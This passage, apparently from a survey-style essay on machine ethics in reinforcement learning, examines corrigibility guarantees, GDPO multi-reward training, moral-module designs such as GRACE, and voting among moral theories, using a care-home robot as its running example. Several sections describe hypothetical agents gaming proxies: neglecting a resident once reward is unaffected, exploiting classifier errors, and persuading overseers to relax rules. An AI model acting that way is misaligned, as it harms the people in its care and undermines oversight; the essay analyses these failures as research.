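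Nayebi acknowledges that corrigibility alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. To prove that his agent does no harm on average, he assumes that the person in charge always switches it off when its plan is worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average. If a nurse approved a plan to neglect Ben, the first assumption would be false and the robot would carry out the plan.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent must learn its utilities. In the one-round game, the chance of failure is at most a constant times the agent's total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 3, so guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% requires an error below about 0.003 on a scale that spans more than 300 points. Wider gaps between the weights would help but would also multiply any errors in the first four utilities.

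For agents that act over many steps, the stated conditions are so strict that they exclude almost every practical agent. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2Wγ/(1 − γ),

where W is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and W is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. Such an agent counts a reward two steps away at about 1% of its value. Even then, with γ at 0.1, the limit on the chance of failure over ten steps is over a billion times the error, multiplied by a further constant. The proofs therefore support the ranking of utilities for single decisions, but they offer little assurance about a robot that works a whole shift.

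### Training language models on several rewards

Developers often train a language model to be accurate, brief and well formatted at the same time. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average totals more likely.

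Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards together before rescaling them discards information. When two answers are each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. An answer that satisfies both criteria then gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so answers with totals of 0 and 2 get −1.41 and 1.41.

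The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). The table gives results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
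| GDPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With both algorithms, training on two separate rewards made the model less accurate than it was before training. Brevity is easier to learn than accuracy. In a smaller model whose progress the researchers plotted, the brevity reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on brevity to three quarters or a half made almost no difference, but rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better. The same idea could apply to a care-home robot, since a polite manner is easier to learn than good care. The designer could reward politeness only after the robot has turned the resident in bed, provided the designer can tell whether it has.

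GDPO is useful when one reward varies much more than another. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert music into programs, uses it because a reward that varies widely can dominate a weighted sum even when the other rewards have substantial weights. But GDPO's rescaling also removes information about the size of a harm. If one of two answers causes harm and the other causes none, the rescaled scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the harm is 1 or 100.

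GDPO also doesn't protect whoever is worst off, because it still adds up the rescaled rewards. If three answers give Ann and Ben (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the lopsided answers get about 0.13 each and the equal one gets −0.26, so training makes equal shares less likely. Adding the rewards causes a similar problem in one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, where three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They expect GDPO to tell the answers apart, but with equal weights the rescaled scores cancel and all three get zero.

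### Keeping bounded goals in balance

Many human needs are bounded. A resident may need about eight glasses of water a day, and both two and thirty would be bad for her. A reward that keeps rising with each glass is wrong whatever weight the designer gives it, so each need requires its own target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can manage such needs when given explicit feedback on each one. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple simulated tasks, with 10 trials of 100 steps. The models had to keep one or more quantities near a target, harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance goals with diminishing returns.

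The models understood the objectives and often did well for many steps. Then they tended to drift, overshooting the targets or maximising one objective while neglecting the rest. Sometimes they began repeating patterns from their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the errors systematically resemble those of an agent maximising a single unlimited quantity, so confusion alone doesn't explain them. The results suggest that separate feedback on each need isn't enough to keep a model attending to all of them. They aren't evidence against multi-objective training, because these models hadn't been trained on the rewards in question.

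Both models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents in a stock-trading simulation kept to their goal well under pressure, but often drifted from it when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Their goal was to maximise profit, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could stop at a fixed target, such as eight glasses of water.

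### Does a separate signal amount to concern?

With separate signals, a designer can limit average harm, put safety before speed, or protect whoever is worst off. She still has to choose the limit, the order or the units of comparison, and these are moral choices, just as choosing the weights in a sum is. She also decides who gets a signal, and a visitor without one is left out, like the bystander in the delivery robot example.

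Smith and colleagues suggest that using several objectives may weaken Goodhart's law, since no single measure comes under so much pressure. The benefit depends on the measures failing independently. If a trick has a 10% chance of fooling each of three independent signals, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three, but that chance may be as high as 10% if all three come from the same staff's reports. In the care home, staff reports, residents' complaints and shift records can all miss the robot's failure to turn a resident at night, and then no rule for combining them will detect it. A pressure sensor in the mattress would, but adding that sensor to a single reward would help too.

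Suppose a designer fits a care robot with a sensor for the resident's comfort, gives comfort its own reward signal, and ranks that signal strictly above every other objective. The robot turns the resident in bed every night, however much battery that uses. If the sensor then fails and the robot learns of the failure, it expects the same comfort reward whether or not it turns her. The next objective then decides, so the robot leaves her and saves its battery. Strict priority therefore protects her only while the robot expects turning her to change the comfort signal.

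## Does an agent need a separate moral component?

To protect the resident when the comfort sensor fails, the designer could give the robot the reason for turning her, which is that she can't move and will otherwise develop sores. That reason holds whether or not the sensor works. If part of the robot acted on that reason regardless of the reward the robot expected, that part would be a moral representation.

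### The flattening argument

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents in sensitive jobs need a separate moral component. An ordinary agent has a single policy that turns what it knows into an action. That policy mixes what the agent has learned about doing its job, what it has learned about right and wrong, and how it weighs one against the other. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem and argue that it makes an agent opaque, brittle, and hard to contest or verify.

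Suppose the care-home robot leaves a resident unturned one night. If its policy is a large neural network, the staff can't tell whether it did so because she seemed comfortable or to save its battery. It may also stop behaving well in a room unlike the ones it trained in. The resident's daughter can complain, but she has no rule or ranking to dispute. An inspector checking whether the robot respects residents has to test everything it does, because no part of it deals only with that question.

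This argument is about policies rather than scalar reward. Training on separate rewards for the task, for Ann and for Ben still usually produces one policy, and Jahn and colleagues say that a target with several dimensions doesn't solve the problem. They also appeal to the view that moral, legal and practical "oughts" can't easily be combined in one decision procedure. Philosophers dispute that view, but the practical complaints don't depend on it.

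### Rules that come from reasons

GRACE splits the policy into parts. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can be almost any existing agent, then chooses the action within those types that best serves its task. A guard blocks the chosen action if it doesn't belong to a permissible type.

The moral module works with types of action because one movement can have many descriptions. Moving a finger may also be pulling a trigger and committing murder, and the moral reasons are against murder, not against moving a finger. Following the philosopher John Horty, the module stores each reason as a default rule, which holds unless a higher-ranked rule overrides it. An overridden rule still applies in other cases. A moral advisor, who might be one person or a committee, corrects the module case by case. Each correction identifies the wrong action,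 the type of action the advisor expected, and the reason for it.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, the second ranked above the first.

Private information → protect it

Explicit wish → follow it

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Only the privacy rule applies, and his location counts as private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant can't usefully alert anyone without saying where he is, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The fault lies in the moral module's rules, which didn't permit reporting, and not in the decision module. The moral module adds a rule permitting such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule.

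Foreseeable harm → report it

Later the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting overrides privacy, but nothing ranks reporting against the patient's wish, so the module permits either option and leaves the choice to the decision module, which calls for help because that best fits its goal of providing good therapy.

Anyone can read these rules, see why the assistant did nothing the first time, and argue about the ranking, which makes the assistant easier to contest than an ordinary policy. But the example leaves the most serious decision to the part of the system that has no moral rules. Suppose the decision module's reward were the number of future sessions. Reporting the patient would lead to 4 sessions. Not reporting him would lead to 10, but with a 20% chance that he is too badly hurt to have any. The expected reward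 for not reporting him is therefore 8, so the module would choose that.

The new rule is also too broad, since it sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be. It would make the assistant disclose the whereabouts of a patient who planned to go skiing with a bad knee. The advisor can correct that too, but may have to make many such corrections. Forty rules form 780 pairs, and although most pairs will never conflict, somebody has to decide which rule takes priority in each pair that does.

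GRACE has another advantage for the resident who needs turning at night. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each skipped turn that nobody notices raises the value the robot assigns to skipping. In GRACE, the rules change only when the advisor corrects the robot, so unnoticed skips don't affect them. If the advisor corrected the robot once during the day and gave the reason that the resident can't move, the rule would apply just as well at night.

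### A robot on a bridge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an early version of this design. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It can knock people into the river by bumping into them, and people sometimes fall in by themselves. Anyone in the water drowns unless the robot rescues them. If the robot has not learned that a drowning person is a reason to act, it continues its delivery. A moral judge then supplies that reason, and the robot adds it as a rule.

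A filter can enforce the duty not to push anyone by removing dangerous moves, but rescuing someone is a separate task, and the robot needs a network trained to do it.

In initial experiments, the robot learned its reasons from the judge's feedback and acted in accordance with them. Dargasz also compared this approach with a multi-objective method that builds moral considerations into the training environment. She describes the results as promising but reports limitations in the architecture and the program.

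The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the robot was recovering rules somebody had already written. Human advisors contradict one another, and sometimes themselves, and it is unclear whether a robot could learn a coherent set of rules from their corrections.

A fixed ranking also ignores probabilities. Dargasz suggests that a robot which ranks rescue above not pushing, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. But the robot would push whether the rescue had a 90% or a 1% chance of success, and the push endangers someone either way. She raises this problem herself and proposes, as future work, ranking reasons by their expected outcomes. That would return to the moral module some of the calculation that the design had moved out of it.

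Jahn and colleagues cite code from this project, and a second program for language models, as proofs of concept. They are still developing a full version and have not yet measured how much the moral module reduces the agent's performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, or how well it learns from real human advisors.

### Separate in design, merged in training

Tennant and colleagues arrange designs on a scale from rules that people write in advance to values that agents learn entirely from experience. Written rules are easy to inspect but may contradict each other. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot caught between two laws stands still while its human colleagues are in danger. Learned values adapt better but come with no guarantees. Tennant and colleagues therefore recommend hybrids that combine explicit principles with learning, as GRACE does. But of the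 four hybrids they examine, only the normative supervisor described earlier keeps its norms outside the reward.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, also specify morality separately from the task and then combine the two. They doubt that an agent can learn ethics only by watching people, because it may learn their habits instead. A care robot that watched tired staff skip turns would learn to skip them. The designer therefore writes an ethical reward that reflects whether an action is obligatory or forbidden and how praiseworthy it is, since some good acts go beyond duty. A step called ethical embedding then combines this reward with the agent's individual reward, giving it enough weight to make the ethical policy the best one.

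In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting a passer-by, or take it to a bin and arrive later. The scores below are invented to show how the weight works.

| Choice | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| Throw it aside and hit someone | 10 | −1 |
| Throw it aside and hit nobody | 9 | 0 |
| Take it to the bin | 7 | 1 |

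If the ethical return is weighted by w, using the bin scores 7 + w. This beats hitting someone (10 − w) when w exceeds 1.5, but beats the harmless throw only when w exceeds 2. The designer therefore has to compare the ethical policy with every alternative, not just the worst one.

The agent trains on the combined total, so by the definition used here it has a carefully weighted reward rather than a moral representation. The separation mainly helps the designer, who can inspect the ethical reward and calculate the weight instead of guessing. But the weight is only right for the environment she calculated it for. If a new employer penalised lateness so heavily that the trip to the bin lost another 10 points, the weight would have to exceed 12. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that ethical behaviour is possible in the environment, and they leave open which moral theory to encode.

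### Voting among moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) addresses the case where a designer isn't sure which moral theory is right. The agent estimates the value of each action separately under each theory, and each theory's influence depends on the designer's confidence in it. Adding up the scores, weighted by confidence, is the obvious way to combine them, but it requires a common unit, and nobody knows how many points of utilitarian harm equal one broken rule.

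One of their two methods, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how widely they vary. They tested it on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit a group of people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, redirect it towards two other people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad. The table shows the method applied to a group of ten, with equal confidence in both theories. For simplicity, it uses the variation within this one decision, whereas the full method averages the variation over all the situations the agent meets.

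| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Redirect towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

The compromise wins, although neither theory ranks it first. Variance voting can fail when the agent gains an option that neither theory would choose. Suppose the only choices are to redirect the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten, and the designer has 60% confidence in the utilitarian theory. The agent redirects the trolley. Now add a "doomsday" button that scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the other. The button widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost vanishes after rescaling, and the agent therefore lets the trolley hit the ten.

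The other method, Nash voting, trains a separate learner for each theory and gives each learner the same budget of votes. The doomsday button doesn't affect it. But in a single trolley decision, the theory held with more confidence determines the choice however many lives are at stake, and the agent never chooses the compromise. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that every deterministic voting method has some such flaw, unless one theory always decides.

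Keeping the theories separate lets a designer adjust her confidence in each one without retraining the agent, provided the agent trained with many different confidence levels. But the agent still doesn't go beyond what a scalar can express. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that once the scaling factors settle, learning the theories' values separately is equivalent to learning from one weighted sum of their scores.

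### Rules, rewards and habits

A different objection is that neither rules nor rewards give an agent a stable character. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules fail when situations are ambiguous or changing, and that following rules doesn't cultivate lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit it. They propose judging an agent by its virtues, meaning dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

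They measure this with a retention ratio, which is how often an agent shows a trait after a change divided by how often it did so before. If the robot turns the resident every time while staff are checking and 80% of the time after they stop, its ratio is 0.8. The ratio should be read alongside the original frequency, since a robot that turns her 10% of the time in both conditions also has a ratio of 1.

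Affinity-based reinforcement learning is one way to create such a disposition. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty, which is λ times the average squared difference between its action probabilities and those of a virtuous template. In an experiment that Ghasemi and Crowley describe, based on the video game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose honest actions more often as λ increased.

A large enough gain in reward can still override a disposition of this kind. Suppose the template turns the resident 90% of the time and each skipped turn saves the robot 1 point. The robot's best probability of turning her is then 0.9 − 1/(2λ), or 80% when λ is 5. If skipping saved 10 points, the same robot would learn never to turn her.

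Ghasemi and Crowley set out a research programme and report no new experiments. They ask whether methods like these can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a scalar again, and suggest that if the methods can't, the limitation may lie in reinforcement learning itself. The architecture they sketch still includes separate rules, which nothing may override. A controller enforces these first, then chooses between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one.

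### Errors an optimiser can find

Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that a moral module is only as good as the corrections it receives, and that an advisor usually sees only part of the situation. If the night staff wrongly believe that letting the resident sleep matters more than turning them, they may teach the robot that ranking, and it will then neglect the resident every night. The rule is written down, though, so a visiting doctor could find it and have it changed.

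Mistakes in recognition are harder to find. A rule about private information or foreseeable harm has no effect until a classifier, usually a neural network, decides that it applies. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly point out that moral rewards need classifiers that recognise injuries, emotional reactions and broken laws. These classifiers may be as opaque and brittle as the single policy that GRACE replaces.

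The decision module makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose 100 plans would save the robot time by hurting or neglecting someone, and the classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A decision module that searches for the quickest permissible plan will tend to choose such a plan, because the harm saves time. This is another case of proxy optimisation, with the list of permissible actions as the proxy.

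Even without errors, the decision module need not value anyone. It may turn the resident on schedule but roughly, and leave her facing the wall, because no rule covers either. Jahn and colleagues claim only that their agent can behave as if it were a moral agent, not that it truly is one. The decision module also does better at its task whenever the advisor relaxes a rule, so a capable one has an incentive to persuade the advisor that residents like being left alone. Jahn and colleagues include manipulation of oversight among the problems future tests should examine.

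A separate moral module can still be useful. A robot's good intentions don't help a resident who gets sores because it forgot her, and a written rule may be the most dependable protection against the kinds of neglect that people can describe in advance. The case for a separate module is weaker for the many small kindnesses that nobody would think to write down.

### Concern within one value function

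The opposing view is that an agent can learn concern for others as part of the value function it uses for everything else. A robot that has cared for many residents in varied conditions might come to value their comfort directly. It would then turn a resident gently and pick up a fallen blanket without a rule for either. People may develop such values through approval reward. An agent that learns a person's objective from evidence would be a compromise between the two views.

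One argument for this view is that an attacker would find such concern harder to remove than a separate module. In support, Tennant and colleagues cite studies of people with brain lesions that suggest a link between moral reasoning and general problem-solving. They also cite a suggestion that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around a language model and leave the underlying model unchanged. That would favour starting moral training early.

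However, designers can't easily correct a concern that attackers can't remove. If a robot with a moral module has learned to report every bad knee, the advisor can change one rule. If the same mistake is spread through a value function, the developers must retrain the robot and hope that nothing else changes. The argument also assumes that training has produced real concern rather than a wish to look attentive.

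### An observation that would separate the views

A test of the two views has to vary the resident's needs independently of the robot's expected reward. In each of the three situations below, the robot is certain that nothing it does will affect its reward, and helping uses only a little battery charge. The moral module's only rule is to turn residents who can't move.

| What guides the robot | She can't move and needs turning | She has recovered and is asleep | Her blanket has fallen off |
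|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Leaves her | Leaves her | Leaves it |
| A fixed habit of turning her | Turns her | Wakes her to turn her | Leaves it |
| The moral module | Turns her | Leaves her | Leaves it |
| Concern for her | Turns her | Leaves her | Puts it back |

The important cases are robots with one value function and no moral module. If they behaved as in the last row, and did so for needs they had never been rewarded for meeting in training, concern would not require a separate component. If robots trained in many different ways all stopped turning the resident as soon as they expected no reward, while those with a module kept turning her, that would support Jahn and colleagues. The retention ratio could measure the difference.

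Jahn and colleagues' planned evaluations don't include this comparison. It would also have to continue after the first night, with the robots still learning. A robot whose value function initially led it to replace the blanket might stop after a month in which helping used up charge and earned no reward. The rule in the moral module would be unchanged, but it still wouldn't cover blankets.
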